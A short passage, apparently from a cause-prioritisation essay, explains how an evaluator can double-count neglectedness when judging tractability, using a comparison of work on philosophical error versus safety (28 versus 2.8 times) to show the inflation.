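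An evaluator can also easily count neglectedness twice. They might rate a problem as highly tractable because a newcomer could write the first serious paper on an important question. But the newcomer has this chance because the field is small, which the evaluator then counts again as neglectedness. If this raised the tractability estimate tenfold, the next person would seem to do 28 times as much good on philosophical error as on safety, instead of 2.8 times. The evaluator should first estimate how much of the problem the field would solve if it doubled in size, and only then account for how few people that requires.
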